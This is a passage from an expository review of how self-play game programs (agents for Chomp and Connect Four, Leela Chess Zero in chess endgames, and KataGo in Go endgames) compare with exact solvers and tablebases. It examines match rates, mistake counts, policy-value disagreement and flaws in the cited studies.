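Kong and colleagues compared three agents. The plain agent learned from self-play in the usual way. The multi-frame agent, which they tried only in Chomp, also saw the two previous positions, an idea they took from Riis's work on Nim. The third agent had an extra term in its training loss:

−Σ q log p,

where p is the prior of each move and q is a target that puts nearly all its probability on the solver's best moves. This pulls the prior towards correct moves but leaves the search and the targets for the value estimate unchanged. Each Chomp agent trained on 7,000 self-play games and each Connect Four agent on 14,000.

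The *match rate* is the share of scored moves that are best according to the solver. In Chomp, no move from a losing position is right, so the solver does not score those moves. The table also gives the number of games without a mistake, the average length of the longest correct run in a game, and, for games with a mistake, the average number of moves before the first one. The last column comes from separate positions that Kong and colleagues reached by playing random legal moves.

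| Game and agent | Match rate in 60 games | Perfect games | Longest correct run | Moves before first mistake | Match on sampled positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chomp 9×10, plain | 487 of 800 (61%) | 0 | 7.9 | 0.0 | 17 of 34 |
| Chomp 9×10, multi-frame | 272 of 563 (48%) | 0 | 4.4 | 0.0 | 6 of 34 |
| Chomp 9×10, solver labels | 1,065 of 1,123 (95%) | 34 | 13.5 | 11.9 | 34 of 34 |
| Chomp 10×11, plain | 484 of 1,021 (47%) | 0 | 7.6 | 0.0 | 14 of 35 |
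| Chomp 10×11, multi-frame | 317 of 685 (46%) | 0 | 5.2 | 0.0 | 10 of 35 |
| Chomp 10×11, solver labels | 793 of 793 (100%) | 60 | 13.2 | none | 29 of 35 |
| Connect Four, plain | 1,700 of 2,165 (79%) | 0 | 17.0 | 0.9 | 33 of 56 |
| Connect Four, solver labels | 1,828 of 2,153 (85%) | 0 | 17.0 | 5.3 | 43 of 56 |

Kong and colleagues describe the plain agents as strong but imperfect players, though they report no matches against other opponents that would show this strength. On both rectangular Chomp boards, the plain agent gave away a won game with its first move in all 60 games, so it was neither an expert nor a champion in Zhou and Riis's terms.

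The plain Connect Four agent matched the solver on 79% of moves in its own games but only 59% of sampled positions. Part of the gap probably comes from easy moves. Late in a game most columns are full, and a player with only one legal move will always match the solver. Even early on, all seven columns can be equally good, as happens twice in a sample game that Kong and colleagues print.

### Why a perfect game is so rare

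None of the 120 Connect Four games was perfect, not even those played by the agent trained with solver labels. We can infer little about either agent from this, because small error rates compound over a long game. If an agent matches the solver with probability p on each move, independently of its other moves, the probability that it matches on all n moves is pⁿ.

The Connect Four games had about 36 scored moves each. The plain agent's chance of playing a perfect game is therefore 0.785³⁶, about 0.0002, or one game in 6,000. For the agent trained with solver labels, it is 0.849³⁶, about 0.003, or one in 360. In sixty games, we would expect 0.01 and 0.17 perfect games respectively, so finding none does not distinguish the two agents. To play half its games perfectly, an agent would need a match rate of about 98%.

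Mistakes are not really independent, and the other measures help show where they occur. If the plain agent's errors in Connect Four were independent, its match rate would imply an average of about 3.7 correct moves before the first mistake and a longest correct run of about ten moves. The actual figures were 0.9 and 17. The agent therefore made many of its mistakes in the opening and then played long stretches correctly.

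In 9-by-10 Chomp, the agent trained with solver labels played 34 perfect games out of 60, while the formula predicts 22 from a match rate of 94.8% over about 19 scored moves per game. The agent made 58 mistakes in the other 26 games. A mistake gives the opponent a winning position and leads to positions that correct play would have avoided, so further mistakes become more likely.

Two sample Connect Four games show that the final result is a poor guide to the quality of play. The plain agent, playing both sides, failed to match the solver on eight of 39 moves. Three of these mistakes only slowed a win or hastened a loss, but the other five changed the outcome under perfect play. The first player gave away a winning position with the opening move, but the second player's later mistakes gave it back, so the game ended with the correct result for the starting position. The agent trained with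 solver labels failed to match the solver on only three of 42 moves in its sample game, but each of these changed the outcome under perfect play, and the second player won.

Such reversals also produce the wrong value labels that Zhou and Riis described. The plain agent's 60 Connect Four games included 814 positions in which the player to move would lose with perfect play, and that player went on to win from 117 of them. The agent with solver labels did no better, with 150 of 863. Its extra training term corrects the prior but not the wrong value labels.

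### What the solver labels changed

The improvement in Chomp was large. On the 10-by-11 board, the agent trained with solver labels played 60 perfect games but missed six of the 35 sampled positions. All 793 scored moves in its games were the first player's, because the second player never had a winning position. The games therefore tested only positions that follow from the agent's own correct play, so it could play them perfectly, as a champion would, without yet being an expert in other positions.

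On the 9-by-10 board, by contrast, the agent matched the solver on all 34 sampled positions but made mistakes in 26 of its 60 games. Random moves shrink a Chomp board quickly, with the first removing about 30% of the squares on average, so the sampled positions may have been easier than the opening of a real game. There were also so few of them that an agent could match the solver on every one and still have weaknesses.

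Showing the agent its recent positions did not help. The multi-frame agent's match rate was lower than the plain agent's on the 9-by-10 board and about the same on the 10-by-11 board. Kong and colleagues point out that a move in Nim changes one heap, while a move in Chomp can change many rows at once, so comparing successive boards gives the network no simple rule for its reply. Their result does not contradict Riis's Nim experiment, because his networks learned from correct answers, not from self-play.

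### Every position in tic-tac-toe

Tic-tac-toe has only a few thousand positions, so a solver can check all of them, which it cannot do for the roughly 4.5 trillion positions in Connect Four. In *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023) trained an AlphaZero agent on 500,000 games of tic-tac-toe, with 25 simulations per move, and compared its value estimate with the true value of every legal position. With search, the agent soon learned to draw against a perfect opponent, which is the best possible result.

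*Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (Grupen, 2023), a longer account of the work, adds a test without search, in which the agent did much worse. The agent sampled each move from the prior instead of playing the most probable one, which makes the network look weaker. If the network gave 95% of its probability to sound moves on each turn, the agent would choose at least one unsound move in about 19% of games with four turns, even if the most probable move was sound every time.

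The value estimates do not have this problem. Grupen and colleagues measured the squared difference between the estimate and the true value. In a won position, the true value is +1, so a squared error above 1 means the estimate was negative, which predicts a loss. A squared error above 3.5 means the estimate was below −0.87. Errors of both sizes occurred, mostly in positions the agent had rarely or never visited in training. In some positions, the prior favored the winning move while the value estimate predicted a loss.

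AlphaZero's training loss doesn't directly require the policy and value outputs to agree, because each has its own target. Search can also hide a bad value estimate in tic-tac-toe, because 25 simulations often reach finished games, where the rules determine the result.

### Measuring the disagreement

To measure the disagreement between policy and value, Grupen and colleagues turned the values into probabilities. If v(a) is the network's value for the position after move a, seen from the side of the player choosing, the value-based probability of that move is

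π_v(a) = e^v(a) / Σ e^v(b),

where the sum runs over all legal moves b. They then computed the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities departs from another:

D = Σ π_p(a) log[π_p(a) / π_v(a)].

Here π_p is the share of search visits each move receives, so the measure compares the network's values with those shares and not directly with the prior.

Suppose a position has three legal moves and the search puts all its visits on one of them. If that move wins, the other two lose, and the network values all three correctly, π_v for the winning move is 0.79 and D is 0.24. If the network has every value backwards, π_v for that move is 0.06 and D rises to 2.76. But if all three moves win and the network values them correctly, each has a π_v of one third and D is 1.10, even though neither the search nor the network has made a mistake. A high average D can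 therefore include harmless choices between equally good moves as well as real contradictions.

Their remedy changes training in two ways. In self-play, the agent sometimes chooses its move from the value-based probabilities instead of the visit shares. With each position it stores, it also stores the rotated, reflected or piece-swapped version whose value estimate differs most from the original's.

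In tic-tac-toe, this cut the average disagreement by about half. The share of positions with a squared value error above 3 fell from about 4% to 0.6%, and the average error that Grupen and colleagues use to measure generalization fell from 1.44 to 0.64. The starting figure of 1.44 is very poor, since a network that always output 0 would never have a squared error above 1. The network also played better without search, but still not perfectly.

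They extended the test to 4-by-4 tic-tac-toe and Connect Four by having a trained agent play 100,000 games against itself, choosing the move its search rated lowest. This led to unusual endgames, from which they kept the positions with a squared value error above 1.

| | 4×4 tic-tac-toe | Connect Four |
|---|---|---|
| Positions kept | 10,241 | 52,768 |
| Average squared value error, plain agent | 2.63 | 2.36 |
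| The same, after the remedy | 1.20 | 1.29 |
| Disagreement, plain agent | 1.41 | 0.975 |
| The same, after the remedy | 0.327 | 0.425 |

Three separately trained networks misjudged the same 4-by-4 positions, so the errors were not accidents of one training run. The comparison favors the remedy, because Grupen and colleagues did not run the same search for positions that the new agent misjudges. Even after the remedy, the average errors are above 1, so always answering 0 would have been more accurate on these positions.

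### Would more training remove the failures?

Small size and too little training may partly explain the errors of Kong and colleagues' Connect Four agents, which played 14,000 training games. This explanation is less convincing for tic-tac-toe, where the agent played 500,000 games, far more than the number of positions. It still missed some positions because it kept returning to good lines of play. When Grupen and colleagues started training games from random legal positions instead, almost all the large value errors disappeared. More ordinary games might have helped little, because the missing positions would have remained rare. Even with random starts, the policy and value still disagreed.

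Grupen and colleagues trained their Connect Four agent on 7.5 million games with 50 simulations per move, more than 500 times as many games as Kong and colleagues used. The agent learned the first player's win but still misjudged the tens of thousands of endgame positions in the table. Longer training made it play much better from the starting position but did not give it reliable values elsewhere.

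Other Connect Four agents also improve with training but don't play as well as the solver. AlphaZero.jl's *Training a Connect Four Agent*, a tutorial for an open-source version of AlphaZero, counts a move as a mistake only if it changes the game's outcome. With 600 simulations per move, its agent made few mistakes in positions where perfect play would end the game within 14 moves. It was weaker in openings and in positions that required longer plans.

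Clausen, Reichhuber and colleagues (2021), in *Improvements to Increase the Efficiency of the AlphaZero Algorithm*, used the stricter standard, under which only the fastest win or slowest loss is correct. Their agents, playing with search, matched the solver on roughly 84% to 92% of test positions over most of their training. They also trained networks directly on the solver's answers for 800,000 positions, but even the best of these reached only 93.5% without search. If that rate held for every move, about one 36-move game in eleven would be perfect, although real games also contain easy moves that the test left out.

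Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer (2026) provide the best test of a larger training run in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play*. Their AlphaZero agents learned Connect Four from about 150 million self-play positions, compared with roughly half a million for Kong and colleagues' agents. The researchers used 32 to 512 simulations per move and checked the results with the same solver on 1,500 positions balanced by stage of the game and difficulty. More simulations per move gave more accurate values.

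A simpler method gave even more accurate values. It trains a network with no policy output to match the best value found by looking one move ahead, instead of the final result of the game. But AlphaZero's search made up for its less accurate values. With 512 simulations, it won slightly more than it lost against an agent that used this network and looked only one move ahead, which averaged −0.09 on a scale from −1 to +1.

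Boige and colleagues then put the better values into AlphaZero's search, keeping its prior and number of simulations the same. The agent spoiled fewer games against the solver at every search budget they tried, so the original values had been worsening its results even after long training and with a large search. The experiment doesn't show why the simpler method learns better values, because that method changes both the training target and, by playing a random move 30% of the time, the positions in the games.

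An agent can also win more games while playing correct moves less often. Clausen and colleagues automatically tuned their agent's search settings based on which versions won. Over 1,000 matches, the tuned version won more games than the original, but its moves matched the solver's less often.

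## Chess endgames: counting Leela Chess Zero's mistakes against perfect tables

Leela Chess Zero is far stronger than the Connect Four and Chomp agents above. Volunteers supply the computing power for its self-play games, and by 2020 it had passed AlphaZero's published strength in chess. In *On the Road to Perfection?*, Haque, Wei and Müller (2022) checked its moves in more than 20 million chess positions with only three or four pieces. Computers have solved every position with so few pieces, though not the full game of chess.

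### Tablebases and outcome-changing mistakes

An *endgame tablebase* is a database of every legal position with a given set of pieces, together with its result under perfect play. A program builds one by working backwards from checkmate. It marks a position as won if the player to move can reach a position that is lost for the opponent, and as lost if every move leads to a position that the opponent wins. It repeats these steps until it can mark no more positions, and the rest are draws. Tables now exist for every ending with up to seven pieces, counting the kings. *Evaluating Strong Engines Against Perfect Endgame Play*, a set of talk slides by Haque, Husna and colleagues, describes eight-piece tables as under construction.

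Haque, Wei and Müller counted a move as a mistake only if it changed the outcome by turning a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. This is the looser of the two standards used for Connect Four, and it treats a slow win the same as a fast one. The test leaves out lost positions because no move can make their result worse.

Under this rule, a program with king and queen against a bare king could give checks forever without making a mistake or delivering mate, because most queen moves keep the win. In a real game, the opponent could claim a draw under the fifty-move rule once each side had made fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. A user describes a similar problem in the forum thread *Leela endgame training?*, complaining that an early Leela network took the longest possible time to win this ending.

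Haque and colleagues asked the program for one move in each position and did not play the endings out, so their counts cannot detect such delays. They leave the fifty-move rule to future work. Their reference answers come from the Gaviota tables, which give the distance to mate in *plies*, or moves by one player. The Syzygy tables, also widely used, give the distance to the next winning capture or pawn move. Lichess' *7 piece syzygy tablebases are complete* explains that this can look unintuitive but protects the result under the fifty-move rule. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Syzygy Bases*, Syzygy also has a separate grade for wins that the opponent can prevent by claiming a draw.

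### Two networks and nine endings

The test covered three endings with three pieces and six with four. In *On the Road to Perfection?*, the master's thesis behind the paper, Haque (2021) limited the four-piece endings to those in which each side has two pieces and can win from some positions. This excludes king, bishop and knight against king, which is notoriously difficult for humans to win. From the nine endings, Haque kept every position where a mistake was possible, meaning that its legal moves led to at least two different results.

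Both networks came from the same training series. The weak one, with a self-play rating of 1717, had received 60 updates since random play. The strong one, rated 3062, was the best in the series up to May 2021. It was also larger, so the comparison reflects network size as well as training. Each network played without search and with 400, 800 and 1,600 simulations. Leela uses 800 in self-play training. Even with these small search budgets, the ending with a queen on each side took 30 days.

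The table gives the number of positions in which each version made a mistake.

| Ending (each side also has a king) | Positions | Weak, no search | Weak, 400 | Strong, no search | Strong, 400 | Strong, 1,600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pawn v. nothing | 8,596 | 390 | 13 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Queen v. nothing | 20,743 | 109 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rook v. nothing | 24,692 | 69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Queen v. queen | 2,055,004 | 175,623 | 12,740 | 3,075 | 36 | 6 |
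| Queen v. rook | 1,579,833 | 141,104 | 3,750 | 4,011 | 46 | 1 |
| Rook v. rook | 2,429,734 | 177,263 | 6,097 | 252 | 0 | 0 |
| Pawn v. pawn | 4,733,080 | 474,896 | 41,763 | 20,884 | 423 | 52 |
| Pawn v. queen | 4,320,585 | 449,807 | 46,981 | 6,132 | 13 | 4 |
| Pawn v. rook | 5,514,997 | 643,187 | 60,605 | 13,227 | 196 | 26 |

The weak network's most probable move was a mistake in 10% of positions across the six four-piece endings, compared with 0.23% for the strong network. With 400 simulations, these rates fell to 0.83% and 0.0035%. Haque and colleagues do not report how often a random legal move would be a mistake, so it is hard to judge how much the weak network had learned.

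Counting mistakes separates the contributions of network and search, which a rating combines. In the four-piece endings, the weak network with 1,600 simulations made 79,991 mistakes, while the strong network without any search made 47,581. Overall, a good network therefore helped more than a moderate search. The reverse was true with a queen against a rook, where the weak network with search made 1,547 mistakes and the strong network alone made 4,011.

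### An error rate that contradicts the counts

Haque and colleagues also split the error rates into won and drawn positions, and found drawn positions easier in many of the endings. That breakdown contains errors. It gives the strong network with 400 simulations an error rate of 0.411% in won positions with a pawn against a rook, twice the rate without search. That rate would mean thousands of mistakes, but the network made 196 in 5.5 million positions, or 0.0036%.

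Haque's thesis repeats the contradiction, giving the rate as a logarithm, −0.3858, with the same count of 196. A logarithm of −2.3858 would correspond to 0.0041%, which fits the count, so the likely cause is a wrong digit. Other rates for this ending also disagree with the counts, and the counts are safer to rely on.

The rates for a pawn against a queen have a different fault. They are fractions labelled as percentages. Read as fractions, they reproduce the counts of 13, 5 and 4 mistakes at the three search budgets, so the true percentages are 100 times the printed figures.

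With this correction, the claim about draws looks weak. Without search, the strong network made mistakes more often in won positions than in drawn ones when each side had a queen or each had a rook. It made mistakes more often in drawn positions with a queen against a rook or a pawn against a queen, and about equally often in won and drawn positions when each side had a pawn.

### Decision depth

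Haque and colleagues sorted the positions by *decision depth* to find out which ones were difficult for Leela. Decision depth is the number of plies to mate in a won position, or, in a drawn position, the number of plies to mate after the losing move that delays mate the longest.

In one of Haque's diagrams, White's queen on a7 checks the black king on a1. Black's two king moves draw. The other three legal moves block the check with Black's queen, which White can capture, and lose in 15, 15 and 17 plies. The decision depth is therefore 17. When the decision depth is low, a fairly short calculation is enough to tell a good move from a bad one.

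Without search, the strong network's error rate was highest at decision depths that contain few positions, even when those depths were low. With a queen against a rook, a search of 400 simulations corrected every mistake below a certain depth, which Haque, Husna and colleagues put at 35. Some errors remained at greater depths, with no clear relation to depth or to the number of positions. In the endings with queen against queen and pawn against queen, a few errors remained even at low depths.

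The network may have learned less about positions at the rare depths because it seldom met them in training, like Grupen and colleagues' tic-tac-toe agent. But depths that are rare in the tablebase may not be rare in training, because the tablebase counts all legal positions and self-play games reach some of these far more often than others. Haque and colleagues did not count the positions in Leela's training games, and list doing so as future work. The rare depths may also be harder for other reasons, for instance because fewer moves preserve the result.

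The length of a win alone is a poor measure of its difficulty. Haque tested Leela on the longest win in the ending with king, queen and rook against king and queen, which takes 131 plies. Of White's four legal moves, two win, one draws and one loses. The network gave the highest prior and the highest value to one of the winning moves, and the search kept selecting it throughout.

### Four positions in detail

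Haque and colleagues followed the search through four positions, each with a winning move and a tempting move that only draws. For each move, the table gives the prior and then the network's value for the resulting position, from the mover's side. The correct value is +1 for a winning move and 0 for a drawing move.

| Ending | Winning move | Drawing move | Simulations before the search chooses a win |
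|---|---|---|---|
| Queen v. queen | Qg1: 0.0974, 0.3477 | Qa1: 0.1065, 0.0067 | a few |
| Pawn v. rook | Kd3: 0.2838, 0.8501 | Kc3: 0.3229, 0.9144 | about 12,000 |
| Queen v. queen | Kb5: 0.0728, 0.2707 | Kd6: 0.0702, 0.2834 | between 400 and 800 |
| Pawn v. pawn | d4: 0.3563, 0.1053 | Kb3: 0.3480, 0.1457 | about 2,700 |

In the first position, the prior slightly favors the wrong queen move, but the value of the right one, Qg1, is higher by 0.341. With the selection formula from the first section and c set to 1, the priors give the wrong move an advantage of only about 0.014 after ten simulations, if each move has had one visit, so the search switches to Qg1 almost at once. Qg1's value of 0.3477 is far too low for a forced mate within five plies, but it only has to be higher than the other moves' values for the search to choose Qg1.

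Both outputs favor the wrong move in the second position. White has a pawn one step from promotion, and Black's rook is giving check. The network gives the position after Kc3 a value of 0.9144, close to that of a certain win, though it is a draw. A third move, Kd5, also wins, but the network gives it a value of only 0.3855 and the search rarely visits it. The decision depth is 59, so proving the win requires looking far ahead. Kc3 has the highest Q value for the first 6,000 simulations. The search takes about 6,000 more to change its choice, probably because the program plays the most visited move and Kc3 had built up a large lead in visits.

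In the third position, search overturns a correct prior. The prior favors the winning move by 0.0026 and the value favors the drawing move by 0.0127, so the network barely distinguishes them. The search's choice depends on how the network evaluates positions deeper in the tree. Up to about 400 simulations, it rates the positions after the drawing move higher, and later it rates those after the winning move higher.

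In the fourth position, White has a king on a3 and a pawn on d2, and Black has a king on b1 and a pawn on g7. After d4, both pawns promote to queens. White then drives the black king to d1 with two checks and gives a third from a1. The king has to step aside, and White captures the queen behind it on g1. The network rates the position after the third check at 0.9934, but that position is 15 plies from the start. The values along the way stay close to 0, so Kb3 remains ahead through 1,600 simulations. At about 2,200, the Q value of d4 rises sharply as the search reaches the winning positions, and from 2,700 the program plays d4.

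All four searches eventually correct their mistakes, unlike the search in the five-heap Nim position, because the network's values become accurate a few moves further on and a deeper tree reaches those moves. Haque and colleagues ran these longer searches only on selected positions, and have not shown that they would also correct the other mistakes left at 1,600 simulations.

### How often search overturns a correct prior

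Haque lists all 19 four-piece positions in which the strong network's most probable move was right and all three searches were wrong. Seventeen have a pawn on each side, and two have a pawn against a rook. Only 12 are distinct, because seven pairs are the same position with the colours swapped, in two cases also reflected left to right. Haque describes a procedure for removing such copies, but it evidently missed some, so the totals for endings with equal material probably include many positions twice. This should have little effect on the error rates.

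Search corrected tens of thousands of the network's mistakes, and only 89 mistakes remained at 1,600 simulations. The 19 cases, though very few out of 20 million, make up about a fifth of those 89. As the simulation budget grows, a larger share of the remaining errors comes from misleading values, and a better prior does little to prevent those errors.

In the most persistent error, White has a king, queen and rook against a king and queen, and is in check. Two moves win and three draw. The network's prior and value both favor the winning rook move, Re5, and so does the search for its first 36 simulations. The search then switches to a drawing king move, and later to another. It switches to the other winning move only after 80,187 simulations. An evaluator who tested this position only at 30 and 100,000 simulations would see a winning move both times and miss the errors in between.

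### Five pieces

That position comes from the only five-piece ending Haque tested, with king, queen and rook against king and queen. The full table has over 120 million legal positions, so Haque drew a random 1% sample. The sample contained 683,022 won and 147,694 drawn positions in which a mistake was possible.

| Simulations | Mistakes in won positions | Mistakes in drawn positions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
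| none | 1.137% | 5.186% | 1.857% |
| 400 | 0.040% | 0.297% | 0.086% |
| 800 | 0.025% | 0.170% | 0.052% |
| 1,600 | 0.011% | 0.105% | 0.028% |

These rates are for single moves, and they compound over a game, as in Connect Four. If mistakes were independent, the network alone would spoil about 37% of wins that took 40 moves, and with 1,600 simulations it would spoil about 0.4%.

The overall error rate in the five-piece ending is eight times the four-piece average without search and about 25 times with 400 simulations. Haque concludes that performance gets worse as the number of pieces increases. The evidence is thin because it compares six four-piece endings with a single five-piece ending, chosen partly for its difficulty. Results from several five-piece endings would be needed to separate the effect of the number of pieces from the effect of the kind of ending.

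### Leela against Stockfish

Sadmine, Husna and Müller, in *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?* (2023), extended the test to 17 endings and added Stockfish, another leading open-source program. They report that Stockfish's "policy" makes mistakes in 1.47% of won and 1.67% of drawn positions, compared with 1.32% and 1.07% for Leela's. They conclude that Stockfish is at least as good with three pieces and that Leela is better in most four-piece endings. They also conclude that Stockfish handles won positions better than drawn ones and Leela the reverse, but the study's design doesn't support any of these comparisons well.

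Stockfish has no policy output. It chooses moves with alpha-beta search, a method that skips lines which cannot affect the choice, and its small neural network returns only an evaluation of the position. Sadmine and colleagues do not explain how they obtained a policy move from it. They may have run a minimal search, or evaluated the position after each legal move and chosen the best. Either way, they compared Leela's prior with moves based on evaluations. Using Leela's own values after each move would have made the comparison closer.

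The strength setting is also a problem. To match the programs' strength, Sadmine and colleagues gave both a rating of 2850, the highest available for Stockfish. Stockfish's *UCI & Commands* describes the rating option as a way to "enable weaker play". A developers' note in NextChessMove's *Dev Builds » 20190714-1247* (2019) explains that Stockfish converts the chosen rating into a skill level and, at reduced levels, sometimes plays a weaker move on purpose. The Stockfish project's FAQ notes that the version in this test exceeded 4000 on some rating lists. If Sadmine and colleagues switched on the strength limit, some of the mistakes they counted may have been deliberate. If they entered a rating without switching on the limit, the rating had no effect and the programs were not matched.

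Leela was also below its best. In the ending with king and queen against king, its raw network made 173 mistakes in 18,081 won positions. In the earlier study, Haque's strong network made none in that ending, and even the weak one made only 109. Sadmine and colleagues do not name the network they used.

They also let both programs search 400 nodes, or positions, in four sets of positions. Both made far fewer mistakes, and Leela still led, but by less. Leela had led without search in all four sets, so the test could not show whether Stockfish would keep its leads in other sets once both programs searched. Equal node counts also favor Leela. Stockfish's network is small because the program relies on evaluating millions of positions per second, and at a million per second 400 nodes take less than a thousandth of a second.

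One of their conclusions conflicts with their figures. They examined won positions in which Black's only piece besides the king is a pawn, and concluded that Leela makes fewer mistakes than Stockfish when that pawn is under attack. They were especially concerned about Stockfish's play with king, queen and rook against king and pawn, because the pawn was under attack in 87% of the positions it misplayed, compared with 51% for Leela. But Stockfish misplayed only 2,388 positions in this ending, while Leela misplayed 10,633. Stockfish therefore made about 2,080 mistakes with the pawn under attack, and Leela made about 5,410. Leela made more such mistakes than Stockfish in five of the eight endings.

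### Training and the failure to win won endings

Haque and colleagues describe their networks as trained by self-play, as in AlphaZero, but Leela's training has also used tablebases to correct the results of self-play games. In *TB Rescoring*, a post on the project's blog, killrducky (2018) described a trial of this method. When a capture or pawn move left five or fewer pieces, the server replaced the game's result with the correct one for the positions leading up to that point. Leela Chess Zero's *Joking FTW, Seriously* (2021), posted in April, gives this kind of correction as the main use of a tool for processing training data. The strong network dates from May 2021, so it probably learned from corrected results.

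If so, its low error rate does not show what self-play alone can teach about endgames. The correction resembles the solver labels that Kong and colleagues used, but it improves only the targets for the value estimate, not those for the prior. It can only correct positions that occur in the games, so a network could still do poorly in rare ones. Stockfish may have had similar help, since Jouni and dkappe (2023) note in a forum discussion, *Stockfish don't need tablebases. Is reason this?*, that the training data for one of its networks was also corrected with tablebases.

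In the thread about Leela's aimless play in a queen ending, one commenter attributes the problem to the tablebase correction. This is plausible, because the correction gives a win in two moves and a win in thirty the same label. If a network learned those labels perfectly, its evaluations would not help the search choose the faster win.

*Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (Braun, 2026) provides more direct evidence about training. Braun trained an AlphaZero-style chess program on a single machine with eight graphics processors. An earlier version of the system left the last part of very long games out of its main training data and searched those moves less deeply, so that noisy positions from long endings would not dominate the data. But the program then often failed to turn an advantage into a win before the game reached its maximum length.

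When the failures were at their worst, the rule excluded about one ply in seven, and 27% to 32% of games reached the length limit. An unfinished game has no result, so the system labelled its positions with the value from a shallow search near the end of the game. Between 36% and 38% of new training positions had such labels. The poor labels made the network worse at finishing games, which led to more unfinished games.

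The episode fits the idea that a network plays badly in positions missing from its training, but it does not isolate that cause, because the same design also reduced the search in those positions. Braun restored the missing endings, ran a full search to label unfinished games, and changed the length limit and the rules for resigning. After these changes the program began to win its won endings again, but Braun did not measure the effect of each one.

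A program can also fail in this way without making any mistake that changes the outcome, if its moves all preserve the win but never bring it closer. One of Braun's changes addressed this by multiplying values by 0.99 for each ply as the search passes them back up the tree. A certain win 10 plies away then counts as 0.90 and one 50 plies away as 0.61, so the search favors the shorter win. Braun did not establish whether this discount helped on its own.

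## Go endgames: KataGo against an exact solver

KataGo, an open-source program based on AlphaZero, is the strongest freely available Go program, and many amateurs and professionals study with it. In *Analysing KataGo*, Husna and Müller (2025) compared its moves with perfect play, following Müller's earlier chess study with Haque and Wei. Go has no endgame tables, so Husna and Müller could not look up the right answers as in chess.

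### Why Go has no endgame tables

Captures in chess remove pieces permanently, so a long game tends towards positions with few pieces, and a computer can list all of those. Go players add a stone on most turns, and late positions can vary enormously. In their talk slides, Haque and colleagues call chess a "converging" game and Go a "diverging" one.

Solvers can solve very small Go boards from the first move. *Solving Go under Positional Superko* (Kharma and Schintke, 2026) solves boards of up to 30 points, but a full board has 361. The answers depend on which version of the rule against repeating positions is used. On a 4-by-7 board, the first player can win all 28 points under a simple version, but wins by only 12 under a stricter one.

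### Splitting the board into regions

Late in a game, the board often splits into separate local fights. Stones that the opponent can never capture act as walls, and a move on one side of a wall doesn't affect the other. Researchers can then use *combinatorial game theory*, the mathematics of games made up of independent parts, to analyze each region separately and combine the results. Nim is a simple example of such a game, and each heap is an independent part.

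Müller and Gasser (1996), in *Experiments in Computer Go Endgames*, work out the values of seven regions in one endgame. Two of them are enough to show the idea. Counting Black's points minus White's, the first region ends at 1 if Black plays there and at 0 if White does. The second ends at 0 if Black plays there and at −2 if White does. Suppose it is White's turn:

| White plays in | Black then plays in | Total for the two regions |
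|---|---|---|
| the first region | the second region | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| the second region | the first region | −2 + 1 = −1 |

If Black is half a point ahead on the rest of the board, White wins by half a point after starting in the second region and loses by half a point after starting in the first.

Larger regions are harder to evaluate because a move may leave a follow-up and the opponent may play elsewhere. The local analysis has to include lines in which one player moves twice in a row. It also has to compare moves by their *incentive*. In *Combinatorial Analysis of Go Endgame Positions*, McMillen (2010) defines this as the difference between a region's value before and after the move. These values are games and not always numbers, so two incentives can be impossible to rank. If one incentive is at least as good as all the others, that move is right whatever else is on the board. Otherwise,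 the solver has to search among the leading candidates.

Husna and Müller used a solver of this kind that Müller had developed in the 1990s. *Decomposition Search* (Müller, 2000) compares the method with an alpha-beta search of the whole board. For an endgame with six regions and 20 undecided points, alpha-beta examined 463,941,123 positions and the solver examined 48. In a full-size problem with 29 regions, the solver found a perfect 62-move line in 1.1 seconds.

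The solver is this fast only when regions are completely independent, which Müller (2003) calls "a rare event" in Go. It also needs positions almost free of *ko*, a situation in which the players could capture and recapture forever if the rules allowed it.

### Four sets of positions from 22 problems

The test positions come from a 1994 book on the mathematics of Go endgames by Elwyn Berlekamp and David Wolfe. It contains 22 problems, labelled C.1 to C.22, in which White moves first and wins by half a point with perfect play. Husna and Müller assembled four sets:

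- The *original* set has the 22 problems as they appear in the book.
- The *modified* set has 22 versions with the same endgame values but clearer walls, so that the solver can confirm that the regions are independent.
- The *perfect games* set has 126 positions, which the solver reached by playing out nine of the modified problems with best moves for both sides.
- The *C.11 subsets* have 371 positions. They come from 21 versions of problem C.11, which leave between 1 and 21 of its 29 regions undecided and settle the rest.

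All 541 positions therefore come from 22 problems, and many differ from one another by a single move. The two larger sets contain much less independent evidence than their sizes suggest.

The weak network had 6 blocks of layers and a self-play rating of 7,098, and the strong one had 18 blocks and a rating of 13,489. Husna and Müller tested each network without search, then with 100 visits (KataGo's term for simulations), and then doubled the number of visits ten times, up to 102,400. They ran every test five times because KataGo's choices can change from run to run. *Analyzing KataGo* (Husna, 2024), the thesis behind the study, reports a 20% to 30% variation in success rates.

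A move counted as correct if it preserved the best possible final score. When White is to move, this is the same as preserving the win, because White wins by only half a point. But in some positions in the two larger sets, Black is to move and already losing, so a mistake only makes the loss bigger.

The table gives the average number of correct moves.

| Set | Positions | Weak, no search | Weak, 100 visits | Strong, no search | Strong, 100 visits |
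|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 22 | 8.8 | 9.6 | 12.8 | 16.2 |
| Modified | 22 | 7.8 | 9.0 | 13.6 | 16.8 |
| Perfect games | 126 | 98.8 | 105.8 | 118.8 | 123.8 |
| C.11 subsets | 371 | 355.6 | 361.4 | 369.6 | 370.0 |

### A gap of 6,390 rating points

Taken literally, the rating difference implies that the weak network would win about one game in ten quadrillion. Yet with 100 visits it solved 9.6 of the original problems on average, while the strong network solved 16.2, and in the C.11 subsets the two were only about two percentage points apart.

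These results are compatible. A game of Go contains many decisions, so a small advantage on each one adds up, and much of the difference between the networks may lie in openings and middle-game fights, which the endgame problems leave out. But the strong network's rating does not reveal that it still fails about a quarter of the original problems with a short search. Husna and Müller mention a similar, earlier surprise in the board game Awari. After researchers solved the game, they found that two top programs, which many had thought almost perfect, played a correct move only 82% and 87% of the time.

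The sets differ in difficulty mainly because they differ in how many moves are correct. Most of the original and modified problems have one or two winning moves, while positions in the other two sets often have four to ten. The larger sets also contain many positions with few undecided points, because the solver had already played out part of the endgame or some regions were settled from the start. Husna found that the strong network made mistakes only in the larger endgames. The weak network failed even in a position with three undecided points, where it played G9 instead of D7, the only winning move.

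As in the chess study, there is no figure for random legal moves, so the weak network's 96% on the C.11 subsets is hard to interpret.

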